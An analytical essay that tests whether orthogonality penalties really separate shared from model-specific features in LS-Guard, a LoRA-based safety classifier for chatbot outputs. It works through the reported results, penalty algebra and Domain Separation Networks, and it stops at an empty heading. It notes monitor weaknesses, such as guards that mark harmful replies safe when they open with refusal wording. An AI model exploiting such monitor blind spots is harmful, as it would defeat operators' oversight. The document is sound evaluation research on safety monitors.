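# Do orthogonality penalties separate shared from model-specific features in safety classifiers?

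## Safety classifiers and the idea of splitting what they learn

A safety classifier, also called a guardrail or monitor, is a model that classifies prompts or responses as harmful or harmless. Companies that offer chatbots run one alongside the language model they want to protect, called the subject model, because safety training makes a language model refuse many dangerous requests but not all. The classifier can check the user's prompt before the subject model answers, or the answer before the user sees it, and the operator can block what it flags.

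Most safety classifiers treat every subject model alike. *LS-Guard* (Liang and Liao, 2026) instead uses one component shared by all subject models and a separate component for each. During training, a penalty pushes these components into orthogonal subspaces, which are roughly regions of the network's internal space at right angles to each other. The idea is that the shared component will learn what is harmful in general, while each separate component will learn what its subject model is vulnerable to. This idea is attractive, but it relies on several assumptions about orthogonality.

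### Harmful requests and answered requests

*Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) defines the task using a classifier G that takes a prompt x and a response s and returns two labels, one for the harmfulness of the prompt and one for that of the response. The formula does not include the subject model that wrote s. *ProGuard* (2025), which extends the task to images, states that the protected model "can be any model" that handles text or images.

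This is reasonable for judging requests, because a request for help with poisoning someone is harmful whichever model receives it. Whether a model will comply is a separate question, and models differ a lot. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the same 200 harmful prompts to 16 language models in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*. Meta's small Llama-3.1-8B complied with 8% of them, while Alibaba's Qwen3-32B complied with 38% in the mode where it reasons before answering. *SORRY-Bench* (2024) also found a wide range among 56 models of that period, which fulfilled from under 10% to more than half of its 440 unsafe requests.

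Models can differ in their overall rates without each having its own pattern of weakness. If one model were more lenient on every topic, a stricter threshold for that model would be enough to adapt the classifier. Some of the variation also depends on the topic and is shared by all models. In the data of Li and colleagues, models declined 95% of requests about violent crimes but only 47% of requests for specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice. Other differences are harder to capture with a single threshold. In SORRY-Bench, Claude 2 and Gemini 1.5 had the strictest overall scores, but they refused different kinds of requests. The Claude 2 models refused almost everything about hate speech and crime. Gemini-1.5-Flash refused everything in the advice categories, including legal advice, where most other models helped.

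Prompt harm and response harm can also differ within a single exchange. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) had annotators separately grade 1,250 prompts and the replies of two OpenAI models on the same four-point scale. When the prompt was harmful, the reply was less harmful 89% of the time. In 40 cases the reply was more harmful than the prompt, and in 32 of those the annotators had graded the prompt safe. Some classifiers account for this difference. For example, *GLiGuard* (2026) treats refusal detection as a separate task from safe/unsafe classification.

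This is why the same classifier can suit some subject models better than others. Suppose it misses 50 out of 1,000 harmful requests. Those misses lead to harmful answers only if the subject model answers the requests instead of refusing them. Karne (2026) argues in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* that a monitor matters most on the requests the subject model does answer. There may be few of these. Karne ran Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT eight times on each of 647 harmful requests, and it complied at least once with 60 of them. A classifier can also block borderline questions that the subject model would have handled safely, which makes the product worse without preventing harm.

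So a classifier could use two kinds of features. Shared features, such as general signs of harm, apply to every subject model. Model-specific features apply to only one subject model, such as the requests that model tends to answer when it should refuse.

### Directions and right angles

At each layer, a neural network represents every piece of the text as a vector, a list of numbers that is often several thousand long. Two numbers are enough to show the geometry, because a vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on squared paper. The vector (3, 4) is the arrow from a starting point, called the origin, to the point three squares right and four squares up.

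The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 3, which is how far (3, 4) reaches to the right when drawn as an arrow from the origin. When one vector has length one, the dot product measures how much of the other lies along its direction. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, and the two arrows meet at a right angle. Vectors whose dot product is zero are called orthogonal.

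A subspace is the set of all points reachable from the origin by scaling and adding a given set of vectors. On the sheet, the horizontal and vertical lines through the origin are both subspaces. Two subspaces are orthogonal when every vector in one is orthogonal to every vector in the other. Moving along the horizontal line never changes the height on the page. The intuition behind the penalty is that if general harm is on one line and model-specific weakness is on the other, a change in one should likewise not affect the other.

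### How a LoRA adapter reads and writes

The components in LS-Guard are LoRA adapters, small trainable additions to a network that otherwise stays fixed. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed them as a cheap way to fit one large model to many tasks. A layer of a network multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W₀. LoRA freezes W₀ and adds the product of two thin matrices, so that the output becomes

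h = W₀x + BAx.

If x has k entries and h has d, then A is an r-by-k matrix and B is a d-by-r matrix, where the rank r is a small number. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so at first the adapter changes nothing. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has 16.8 million entries, while an adapter for it with r = 16 has about 131,000, less than one percent as many. Since all adapters share the frozen network, a hundred adapted versions of GPT-3 would take up 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes, by the estimate in the LoRA paper. This makes it practical to keep one adapter per subject model.

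Each row of A is a direction in the input space, and Ax is the list of r dot products of x with those directions, so A reads r quantities from the input. Each column of B is a direction in the output space, and B writes to the output by adding its columns together, weighted by the entries of Ax. *Asymmetry in Low-Rank Adapters of Foundation Models* (Zhu, Greenewald and colleagues, 2024) likewise describes A as extracting features from the input and B as using them to create the output. An adapter therefore reads from one subspace and writes to another, and two adapters can be orthogonal in the subspaces they read from while overlapping in the subspaces they write to, or the reverse.

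In LS-Guard, the central expert is the adapter that runs for all subject models, and each specific expert is an adapter that runs for only one. An orthogonality penalty is a term in the training loss that grows when two sets of weights or features overlap geometrically. Different forms of the penalty measure different kinds of overlap.

### Orthogonal, uncorrelated, independent

Orthogonality is a relation between directions. Describing information requires different terms, because information concerns what can be predicted from what in the data.

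A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal values to test what they can read from them. If a probe can tell from an adapter's output which subject model is in use, that output carries information about the subject model. (Probes also have a second career as safety monitors in their own right, working on the subject model's internal values instead of its text.)

Correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Two quantities are statistically independent if knowing one gives no information about the other, a much stronger condition than zero correlation, which it implies. *Orthogonal Functions and Transforms*, a university slide deck, calls X and Y uncorrelated if the average of their product equals the product of their averages, orthogonal if the average of their product is zero, and independent if their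 joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities.

Two variables can be uncorrelated and still be dependent. For example, let X be −1, 0 or 1 with equal chance, and let Y be X². The averages of X and XY are both zero, so X and Y are uncorrelated and also orthogonal in the statistical sense, yet X determines Y. A probe that can only place a single cut-off on X does no better than always guessing Y = 1, while a more flexible probe is right every time.

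Two parts of a classifier are separated when each carries its own kind of information and not the other's. Leakage occurs when information about one factor appears in the part meant for the other. Separation is harder to assess when the factors are correlated. Language models refuse requests about violent crime far more often than requests for advice, so even a part that encoded only one model's tendency to answer would allow a fair guess at the topic, and through the topic at the harm. Full statistical independence between the parts may therefore be unrealistic, and a test for leakage has to account for that.

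### From a penalty to a meaning

To get from an orthogonality penalty to shared and model-specific features, one has to take three steps:

1. The penalty makes the subspaces orthogonal.
2. Orthogonal subspaces hold different information.
3. That information is general harm on one side and model-specific vulnerability on the other.

Any of these can fail while the other two hold. The penalty is one term in a sum that also rewards correct classification, so training compromises between them, and the subspaces may end up far from orthogonal. The features can still be separable in that case. For example, if a network represents general harm along (1, 0) and vulnerability along (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart, the second coordinate gives the vulnerability and the first minus the second gives the harm.

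Two parts can be exactly orthogonal and still hold the same information. Suppose a network encodes its classification, +1 for harmful and −1 for harmless, along both the horizontal and vertical axes. The axes are orthogonal, but every prompt lands on (1, 1) or (−1, −1), so each coordinate determines the other and the second part adds no information.

Even if the two parts hold different information, the names "harm" and "vulnerability" may not describe it. For example, the central expert might have learned blunt vocabulary, and the specific expert the phrasing typical of one subject model's replies, since either could help predict a label. Existing classifiers do take such shortcuts. Karne found that guards partly treat explicit wording as harm, and *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) documents guards that change their verdict on a response from harmful to harmless when it opens with the wording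 of a refusal.

Designers of earlier systems with several LoRA adapters noticed that the A matrices from different tasks were nearly alike and attributed this to knowledge the tasks shared. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B on classification and on summarization, initializing A with either the same or different random values. With the same initialization, the A matrices were highly similar across the two tasks. With different initializations, the similarity disappeared, even between two runs on the same task, so it had come mainly from the initialization. Using an orthogonality penalty to separate knowledge relies on the same kind of inference from weights to what they encode, except that a lack of overlap is taken as evidence of a lack of common knowledge.

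### Better classification and interpretable parts

A developer might divide a classifier for either of two easily confused reasons. One is better classification, meaning fewer missed attacks and fewer needless blocks. The other is interpretability, meaning that someone can correctly say what a given component has learned. Liang and Liao claim both higher detection scores and "interpretable profiling of model-specific risks".

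Separating features and improving a classifier's scores are different results, and a penalty could achieve either without the other. Zhu and colleagues showed that an adapter performs nearly as well when matrix A keeps its random starting values and training adjusts only matrix B, even though the random directions in A have no identifiable meaning. A penalty might likewise raise a classifier's scores just by keeping the adapters from duplicating each other, regardless of what each one learns. A classifier with cleanly separated features might also do worse than one without them, if some information that would have helped one part is now available only to the other.

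Someone who only wants a filter can rely on the detection scores. Those scores don't test whether each expert learned what its name describes. A company depends on that if it treats a specific expert as a report on its own model's weak points, or if it reuses the central expert on a new model in the belief that it contains only general harm.

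## The classifier that makes the claim, and its own results

To build LS-Guard, Liang and Liao first profile each subject model by sending it harmful requests and labelling its replies, then train the classifier on this data. They report better detection than existing guards, and four further results that they interpret as signs that the adapters have different functions.

### Six subject models, one set of requests

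The subject models are GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Mistral, Claude, Qwen and Gemma. All six receive the same requests, so the training data from each model differs only in the replies. The requests come from Aegis2.0, a dataset of 34,248 prompts and conversations for training safety classifiers (Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues, 2025).

The annotators of Aegis2.0 labelled whole conversations. A conversation can count as unsafe because of the request even when the model refused, so the label doesn't show whether the reply was harmful. Ghosh and colleagues therefore had three language models, which they call a jury, judge the replies by majority vote. When they trained on the conversation labels instead of the jury's, the F1 score on the replies in one benchmark fell from 0.753 to 0.511. F1 combines precision (the share of flagged items that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful items that the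 classifier flags) into one number between 0 and 1.

Liang and Liao use the same three juror models, two from Mistral and one from Google's Gemma family. Both families are also among the subject models, so jurors help grade some replies from models in their own family. Ghosh and colleagues picked this combination because its labels correlated best with those of WildGuard, an existing safety classifier, so the jury may share some of WildGuard's mistakes.

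People checked 100 of the jury's labels for LS-Guard, with an accuracy of 94.5% and a kappa of 0.52. Kappa corrects agreement for luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect. A kappa of 0.52 is consistent with 94.5% agreement if one label is rare. If both figures compare the jury with people, chance agreement is about 0.89, which is what one would expect if about 94 of the 100 replies had the same label. Giving every reply that label would also have been right about 94% of the time. The check would then have included only about six replies with the rarer label, too few to tell how well the jury recognizes them.

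### The loss and the mixing weight

The frozen network under the adapters is Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Each expert has rank 16 and covers all of the network's linear layers. The training loss has three parts:

L = L_class + α L_orth + β L_stab.

L_class rewards correct classification. L_orth is the orthogonality penalty, with strength α. L_stab, with strength β, limits changes to the central expert's weights to keep that expert from drifting toward any one subject model's data.

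No part of this loss refers to general harm or to vulnerability. L_class rewards any feature that helps predict the jury's labels, and the other two terms constrain the weights. If the experts acquire the intended meanings, those meanings must come from the data each expert is trained on. The central expert is trained on replies from all six subject models, which favors features that help across all of them. Each specific expert is trained on replies from only one model, but those replies also contain general signs of harm, so learning these signs helps it too.

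LS-Guard classifies an input using a central expert and a specific expert, balanced by a mixing weight γ. It uses only the central expert at γ = 1 and only the specific expert at γ = 0.

Liang and Liao also propose keeping the classifier up to date with little retraining. When a subject model changes, they would profile it again and retrain only its specific expert. This assumes that the central expert holds nothing tied to the model's old version.

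### Detection scores

The table gives scores for LS-Guard and for two reduced versions that Liang and Liao trained without one kind of expert. Each cell shows F1 and then AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. AUPRC summarizes precision and recall over all cut-offs, so it measures how well a classifier ranks harmful items above harmless ones.

| Subject model | Full LS-Guard | Without central expert | Without specific experts |
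|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.890 / 0.950 | 0.86 / 0.92 | 0.87 / 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.883 / 0.940 | 0.86 / 0.91 | 0.85 / 0.92 |
| Mistral | 0.876 / 0.932 | 0.85 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.92 |
| Claude | 0.960 / 0.994 | 0.93 / 0.96 | 0.94 / 0.97 |
| Qwen | 0.978 / 0.996 | 0.95 / 0.97 | 0.96 / 0.98 |
| Gemma | 0.974 / 0.990 | 0.94 / 0.96 | 0.95 / 0.97 |

LS-Guard does better overall than the existing guards in the comparison, although a baseline beats it in some entries. For GPT-3.5, its F1 is 0.071 higher than that of WildGuard, the best of the guards that Liang and Liao tested without training them on the new data.

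However, the GPT-3.5 results for five off-the-shelf guards match scores from a test that did not involve GPT-3.5. The F1 scores are 0.378, 0.768, 0.496, 0.773 and 0.819, exactly what Ghosh and colleagues had already published for the same guards classifying the prompts in the Aegis2.0 test set. If LS-Guard's 0.890 comes from GPT-3.5's replies, it is not comparable with these five scores. If it comes from the Aegis2.0 prompts, the comparison is fair, but the score measures how well LS-Guard recognizes harmful requests, which does not depend on GPT-3.5.

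In the second case, a natural comparison is AegisGuard, the classifier that Ghosh and colleagues trained. It also adds a rank-16 LoRA adapter to a Llama model of the same size, and it has no model-specific parts. AegisGuard scored 0.868 on those prompts, and LS-Guard without its specific experts scored 0.87.

Off-the-shelf guards drop to an F1 of around 0.2 on three of the six subject models. LS-Guard without its specific experts is a single guardrail for all six, and its F1 never goes below 0.85 in Liang and Liao's own table. This contradicts their explanation that the off-the-shelf guards' swings come from the limits of using a single guardrail for every model. A shared adapter could learn from the training data whatever the off-the-shelf guards lacked.

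One possible cause of the drop is the share of unsafe replies, which Liang and Liao do not report for any subject model. Suppose a guard catches 80% of unsafe replies and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. If 500 out of 1,000 replies are unsafe, its F1 is 0.84. If only 20 are unsafe, it flags 16 of them along with 98 safe replies, and its F1 falls to 0.24 even though both rates are unchanged.

An imbalance toward unsafe replies would instead inflate a classifier's scores. If 95% of replies were unsafe, flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.974, which happens to be LS-Guard's score for Gemma. LS-Guard would still be doing more than flagging everything in that case, because its AUPRC for Gemma is 0.990 and random ranking would reach only about 0.95. But without the share of unsafe replies for each subject model, it is hard to tell how much of a difference between two models' scores comes from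 the classifier and how much from the mix of labels.

LS-Guard also does well on three benchmarks it was not trained on: BeaverTails, ToxicChat and WildGuardMix. Liang and Liao ran these tests for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral, and LS-Guard beat AegisGuard in every test, by 0.012 to 0.043 F1. This is good evidence that its detection carries over to other requests, but much weaker evidence about how the experts divide the work.

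### Training without one of the experts

Removing either kind of expert lowers every score in the table. F1 falls by 0.023 to 0.034 without the central expert and by 0.016 to 0.033 without the specific experts. Liang and Liao conclude that the central expert provides the foundation of shared safety knowledge, while the specific experts adapt to each subject model.

Both effects are small, and the difference between them is smaller. The two reduced versions, each missing one expert, score within 0.01 of each other for every subject model on both measures. For Llama 3 8B, the order in F1 is reversed, and removing the specific expert lowers the score more. Liang and Liao do not report results for different random seeds, which determine an adapter's starting values, among other things. In a similar setup, Ghosh and colleagues report that the standard deviation of F1 over three seeds was mostly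 below 0.01 but reached about 0.02 on one benchmark. A difference of 0.01 between two versions could therefore easily be noise.

The drop from the full classifier is more convincing because it appears for all six subject models. But the version without specific experts uses one adapter for all six, so a single unlucky training run would lower all six scores.

Even if the drop is real, it could be because the reduced versions use fewer trainable weights, regardless of what each adapter learns. The full classifier runs two rank-16 adapters on each input, while the reduced versions run one. A single rank-32 adapter trained on all the data would have tested this, but the ablation does not include one.

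A more basic problem is that Liang and Liao removed the expert before training, so the one that remained could learn whatever the missing one would have learned. The specific experts score 0.85 to 0.95 without a central expert, so they can learn to detect harm in general. But these scores don't show whether they do so when trained alongside a central expert, which is the situation the claim is about.

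### Changing the balance between the experts

The experiment with γ comes closer to answering this. Liang and Liao varied γ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 for GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B and Mistral. Scores rose to a peak near γ = 0.7 and then fell. They attribute the peak to complementarity, arguing that too much weight on the central expert obscures model-specific cues and too little underuses shared principles.

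The low end of the curve is more informative than the peak. The plot's F1 axis starts at 0.84, so LS-Guard scores at least about that much even at γ = 0, where the central expert contributes nothing. The full classifier scores 0.876 to 0.890 for these three subject models. If all general knowledge of harm were in the central expert, switching it off should lower F1 much more.

This reading assumes that Liang and Liao trained the experts together once and then changed only the balance, γ. They most likely did, since they introduce γ as part of inference (using the finished classifier) and do not mention retraining for each value. If they did retrain, the run at γ = 0 would be much the same as the version without a central expert, and no more informative.

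Language models can detect a good deal of harmful content before anyone trains them as classifiers. Ghosh and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a slightly later version of the frozen network in LS-Guard, only a prompt listing the categories of harm. Without further training, it averaged an F1 of 0.738 over four tests, compared with 0.808 for their trained classifier. So a score of 0.84 at γ = 0 could mean that the specific expert has learned general signs of harm, or that it relies on signs the frozen network already detects.

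Running the network with both experts off would help distinguish these two possibilities, but Liang and Liao do not report such a run. Neither possibility fits the intended design well. Either the specific expert has learned about general harm, or much of the general knowledge is in the frozen network and the central expert holds less of it than its description suggests.

As for the peak, two experts that had learned exactly the same thing could produce it as well. Suppose both estimate one and the same quantity, how harmful a reply is, and that each makes its own random errors. Averaging the two estimates cancels some of the errors. If the errors are independent, with variance c for the central expert and s for the specific one, the variance of the weighted average is

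γ²c + (1 − γ)²s,

which is smallest at γ = s / (c + s). The best γ is 0.7 when s is 7/3 of c, in other words when the specific expert is somewhat noisier. That would not be surprising, since it learns from one subject model's replies while the central expert learns from six times as many. Adapters spread over many layers do not combine as simply as two estimates, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that a peak between the extremes is possible without any division of labour.

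### Changing the strength of the penalty

Liang and Liao also varied α, the strength of the orthogonality penalty. As α increases from zero, the scores rise and then fall. They take this to mean that the experts need moderate orthogonality to disentangle shared from model-specific knowledge. Performance also suffers when β, the strength of the stability term, is too low or too high.

The rise suggests that the penalty is useful for detection. But the plot shows only detection scores, and many penalties that have nothing to do with separating knowledge produce a similar curve, because a small penalty reduces overfitting while too large a penalty prevents the network from learning.

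The fall is harder to reconcile with the claim. Liang and Liao suggest that a badly chosen α can "impede the beneficial sharing of safety knowledge". If sharing between the experts helps, they may still have a good deal in common at the value of α that gives the best detection. A developer who chooses α by detection score is therefore not selecting for the cleanest separation. Liang and Liao also don't report the values they chose for α and β, so it is difficult to say how strongly the penalty acted in the final classifier.

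### A picture of the weights

The most direct evidence for separation comes from Liang and Liao's t-SNE plots of the weights of the central expert and three specific experts. t-SNE draws points from a high-dimensional space in two dimensions while trying to keep close neighbours close. The experts' weights overlap heavily without the orthogonality and stability terms, but each expert forms its own cluster when both terms are included. Liang and Liao describe the second plot as showing how LS-Guard separates shared and idiosyncratic subspaces.

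The penalty rewards less overlap, so the plot mainly confirms that the penalty affected training. That is useful to know, but the plot shows only the geometry of the weights, not what they encode.

The t-SNE plot is also a poor measure of how close the experts came to being orthogonal. Two tight groups of points around (4, 0) and (4, 2) would form distinct clusters, although the arrows to them from the origin are only about 27 degrees apart. t-SNE is also built to show which points are neighbours and does not preserve angles. Measuring orthogonality would require computing the overlap from the experts' weights.

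In the plot without the penalty, Liang and Liao say, experts trained in isolation on different subject models' data end up with very similar weights. This similarity may have little to do with what the experts learned, since Ban and Ji found that identical starting values can have the same effect.

If the similarity does come from learning, it weakens the case for model-specific experts, because a classifier would learn mostly the same things from the replies of GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Mistral. The penalty would then be pushing apart adapters that have little need to differ, and the easiest way to satisfy it might be to encode the same knowledge in different weights.

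### What a specific expert could learn instead

Even if each specific expert learns something the central expert does not, that may not be the subject model's vulnerabilities. It might instead learn how often the subject model gives unsafe replies or how it phrases them, which are simpler and would also help it predict the jury's labels.

When a reply is ambiguous, whether a classifier should flag it can depend on how often the subject model gives unsafe replies. Li and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe replies to 8% of harmful requests and Qwen3-32B to 38%. Suppose a reply has a feature that is four times as common in unsafe replies as in safe ones. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by four. For Llama-3.1-8B, the odds of an unsafe reply rise from 8:92 to 32:92, a probability of 26%. For Qwen3-32B, they rise from 38:62 to 152:62, or 71%. A classifier that flags anything above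 50% should therefore flag the reply if it came from Qwen3-32B but not if it came from Llama-3.1-8B.

A specific expert can improve detection by learning just one number, which shifts all its scores up or down. This number is specific to the subject model, but it contains no information about which requests that model tends to answer. An operator could get the same benefit by setting a different threshold for each subject model.

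The results for LS-Guard suggest that the specific experts do something besides adjusting for how often a subject model misbehaves. Moving every score for one subject model by the same amount can change F1, because it changes which replies get flagged. It doesn't change AUPRC, which depends only on how the replies are ranked. Without the specific experts, AUPRC falls by 0.012 to 0.024. This inference assumes that these differences are more than noise and that Liang and Liao calculated AUPRC separately for each subject model, as their table suggests.

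The classifier could be recognizing the subject model's style. Aegis2.0 contains a clear example of style predicting the label. Most of its replies come from Mistral-7B, an early model that complied with many harmful requests. To add more refusals, Ghosh and colleagues had Gemma-2-27B write 5,200 replies that avoid engaging with the request, and labelled them all safe. A classifier that could tell Gemma's writing from Mistral's would label all 5,200 correctly without considering whether the content was harmful.

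Training on other datasets can also lead classifiers to rely on wording. *When Refusal Looks Safe* links the refusal shortcut to datasets such as the widely used WildGuardMix, where every refusal of a harmful prompt is labelled harmless. Guards trained on Aegis2.0 rely on the shortcut much less, probably because the 5,200 replies avoid harm in many ways, such as explaining the dangers or changing the subject. LS-Guard may lack this protection because it learns from its subject models' replies, and each model may usually refuse in only a few ways.

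A specific expert processes one subject model at a time, so it could easily learn such habits, for instance that one model opens its refusals with an apology while another starts by offering an alternative. Such a feature would be model-specific, and it would improve the ranking of replies and therefore AUPRC. But it would only help recognize that the model has refused. It would not help predict which kinds of dangerous request the model is likely to answer, and a small update to the model's tone could make it useless.

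Liang and Liao do not report probing what each expert encodes or testing one subject model with another's expert. The scores they found could come from experts that learn a model's weak points, detect its style, or adjust the threshold and add some capacity.

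## What each orthogonality penalty does and does not constrain

The results for LS-Guard don't establish what each expert has learned. We can partly answer that question with algebra, without further experiments, by assuming that training drives the orthogonality penalty to zero, which is the best case for the claim. The penalty's formula then determines what must be true of the experts, and different formulas constrain quite different things.

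### Four formulas for overlap

Let ΔW = BA be the change that an adapter makes to a weight matrix, and let h = ΔWx be what the adapter writes when it reads the input x. The superscript ᵀ swaps a matrix's rows and columns, and ‖M‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries of M. There are at least four ways to penalize overlap between two experts i and j:

- The weight-product penalty, which Liang and Liao use in LS-Guard, multiplies the two changes as matrices: ‖ΔWᵢᵀΔWⱼ‖², added up over all pairs of experts.
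- The flattened-weight penalty writes out the entries of each ΔW as one long vector and squares the dot product: (vec ΔWᵢ · vec ΔWⱼ)².
- The per-example penalty squares the dot product of what the two experts write for the same input, and adds this up over the examples: Σₙ (hᵢ(xₙ) · hⱼ(xₙ))².
- The batch penalty stacks what each expert writes for a batch of examples into a matrix H, with one row per example, and multiplies the matrices: ‖HᵢᵀHⱼ‖².

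All four penalties are zero when an adapter changes nothing, as is normally the case when LoRA training starts. Halving both adapters' changes divides each penalty by 16 without altering any angle. A low penalty can therefore result from small weights rather than orthogonality.

### Where the adapters write and what they read

The weight-product penalty is zero exactly when the two experts' output subspaces are orthogonal. The entry in row p and column q of ΔWᵢᵀΔWⱼ is the dot product of column p of ΔWᵢ and column q of ΔWⱼ. The penalty adds up the squares of these entries, so it is zero exactly when every column of ΔWᵢ is orthogonal to every column of ΔWⱼ. Each expert's output subspace consists of all weighted sums of the columns of its ΔW, so the two subspaces are orthogonal exactly when the columns are.

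What the experts read is a different matter. Writing out the adapters gives

ΔWᵢᵀΔWⱼ = Aᵢᵀ(BᵢᵀBⱼ)Aⱼ.

If BᵢᵀBⱼ is zero, the whole product is zero for any Aᵢ and Aⱼ, including identical ones. Even when the penalty is not zero, it never compares the two sets of reading directions. With M = BᵢᵀBⱼ, its value is the sum of the diagonal entries of

Mᵀ(AᵢAᵢᵀ)M(AⱼAⱼᵀ).

The matrix AᵢAᵢᵀ contains only dot products between rows of the same adapter. Rotating all the rows of Aᵢ together therefore leaves the penalty unchanged, even if the input subspaces of experts i and j go from identical to orthogonal.

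LS-Guard's experts can also all be orthogonal to one another without losing information. Each of the seven has rank 16, so together they need at most 112 directions in a layer with, say, 4,096 outputs.

The penalty sums over all pairs of experts. One central and six specific experts make 21 pairs, 15 of which are between specific experts. So even if two subject models share a weakness, the penalty pushes their experts to represent it in different directions.

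The flattened-weight penalty is weaker. The dot product of the flattened matrices is the sum of the diagonal entries of ΔWᵢᵀΔWⱼ, so it is zero whenever the whole matrix is zero, but positive and negative diagonal entries can cancel and off-diagonal entries don't count. For adapters of rank 1, each with one reading direction a and one writing direction b, the two penalties are

- weight-product: |aᵢ|²|aⱼ|²(bᵢ · bⱼ)²
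- flattened-weight: (aᵢ · aⱼ)²(bᵢ · bⱼ)².

Suppose one expert reads along (1, 0), the other reads along (0, 1), and both write along (1, 0). Their flattened matrices are (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0), so their dot product is zero. But the weight-product penalty is 1, because both experts write along the same direction. A zero flattened-weight penalty can therefore mean that the experts read in orthogonal directions, that they write in orthogonal directions, or, at higher ranks, that some overlaps cancel out.

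### The same information written twice

Since the weight-product penalty leaves reading free, two experts can satisfy it while holding the same information. Let both read along a = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose that this direction measures general harm. For the input x = (1, 2), each expert obtains

0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

The central expert outputs this number on the first axis, as (2.2, 0), and the specific expert outputs it on the second, as (0, 2.2). The output subspaces are orthogonal, so the weight-product penalty is zero, as are the flattened-weight and per-example penalties. Yet for every input, either expert's output determines the other's.

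Training might well produce such a copy, since signs of general harm help every expert. If the experts also start from the same random A, the similarity Ban and Ji found suggests they will keep reading much the same directions. Changes in B alone can then reduce the penalty to zero.

The batch penalty is positive for the copy. With this single example as the batch, HᵢᵀHⱼ has one nonzero entry, 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84, and the penalty is 4.84², or about 23.4. The reason becomes clear when the formula is written out for two adapters, with the inputs as the rows of a matrix X:

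HᵢᵀHⱼ = Bᵢ(AᵢXᵀXAⱼᵀ)Bⱼᵀ.

The batch penalty has the reading matrices on the inside of its formula and compares them on actual data. If neither expert's writing directions are redundant, the penalty is zero exactly when the bracketed part is zero, regardless of where the experts write. The batch penalty therefore constrains what the experts read from the data, whereas the weight-product penalty constrains where they write.

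The per-example penalty can also miss duplicated information when both experts write to the same plane. If the central expert writes (u, v) and the specific expert writes (−v, u), the second vector is the first rotated by 90 degrees. Their dot product is −uv + uv = 0 for any u and v. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) give −12 + 12 = 0. The experts again hold identical information, even though their outputs are orthogonal on every example.

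Making the reading directions orthogonal too would rule out an exact copy of one reading, but it would not make the readings independent. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, prove that in three or more dimensions neither orthogonality nor independence implies the other. To show that orthogonality does not imply independence, they draw vectors at random from a sphere of radius one. The coordinates are readings along orthogonal directions, but their squares must add up to 1. If the first coordinate is 0.9, no other can be larger than about 0.44, so the first gives information about all the rest. To show that independence does not imply orthogonality, they construct data in which two readings are independent although their directions are not orthogonal.

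Some experimental evidence also suggests that orthogonal outputs are not enough to separate concepts. In *Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) combined adapters that had each learned one concept, such as an object or a style. Their method guarantees that the merged adapters' outputs are strictly orthogonal, but they found that this "does not lead to the semantic disentanglement" that earlier work had emphasized.

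### Domain Separation Networks

The batch penalty comes from image recognition. In *Domain Separation Networks*, Bousmalis, Trigeorgis and colleagues (2016) trained a classifier on labelled images from one domain, such as computer-generated traffic signs, for use on unlabelled images from another, such as photographs. Like Liang and Liao, they split the network into a part shared by both domains and a private part for each.

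A shared encoder turns every image into shared features, and each domain's private encoder turns its images into private features. The classifier receives only the shared features. A decoder receives the sum of both and has to reconstruct the image. The training loss is

L = L_task + α L_recon + β L_difference + γ L_similarity.

L_difference is the batch penalty between the shared and private features, summed over the two domains. L_similarity makes the shared features of the two domains similar. In the version that worked best, a second classifier learns to predict from the shared features which domain an image came from, while the shared encoder learns to make this prediction difficult.

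The separation between shared and private features therefore depends on much more than the penalty. The similarity loss removes domain information from the shared features. The reconstruction loss prevents the private encoders from outputting only zeros, which would immediately reduce the batch penalty to zero. The classifier never receives the private features, so recognition cannot depend on them. LS-Guard has none of these safeguards, since its loss contains no reconstruction or similarity term and its specific experts contribute directly to the classification.

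To test the batch penalty, Bousmalis and colleagues removed it from their best model. They also tried keeping the penalty but replacing the reconstruction error, which tolerates changes in overall brightness, with an ordinary squared error. The table gives the percentage of target images that each version classified correctly.

| From → to | Full model | Without batch penalty | Ordinary squared error |
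|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits → digits on photo backgrounds | 83.23 | 80.26 | 80.42 |
| Synthetic digits → house numbers | 91.22 | 89.21 | 88.98 |
| House numbers → handwritten digits | 82.78 | 80.54 | 79.45 |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 93.01 | 91.89 | 92.11 |

Removing the penalty lowers accuracy on the target images by 1.1 to 3.0 percentage points. The penalty therefore consistently helps classification, but the accuracy gain does not show that it separates features. Changing the reconstruction error lowers accuracy by about as much, and nobody would take that drop as evidence of separation.

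The evidence for separation itself comes from pictures that Bousmalis and colleagues made by running the decoder on the shared features alone and on the private features alone. For digits on photo backgrounds, the decoder reconstructed the digit from the shared features and the background from the private ones. These pictures are better evidence than accuracy because they partly show what each set of features contains. But the dataset was an easy case, since each image combined a digit with an unrelated photograph. Bousmalis and colleagues describe the pictures for their other datasets as less clear.

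Bousmalis and colleagues introduced the penalty in 2016 as a loss that "encourages independence" of the shared and private features. But in *Unsupervised Multi-Target Domain Adaptation* (2018), Gholami, Sahu and colleagues, including Bousmalis, wrote that the constraint "may not be strong enough to remove redundancy". They added that it compares private features only with shared ones, so two domains' private features may duplicate each other.

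### Uncorrelated features can still share information

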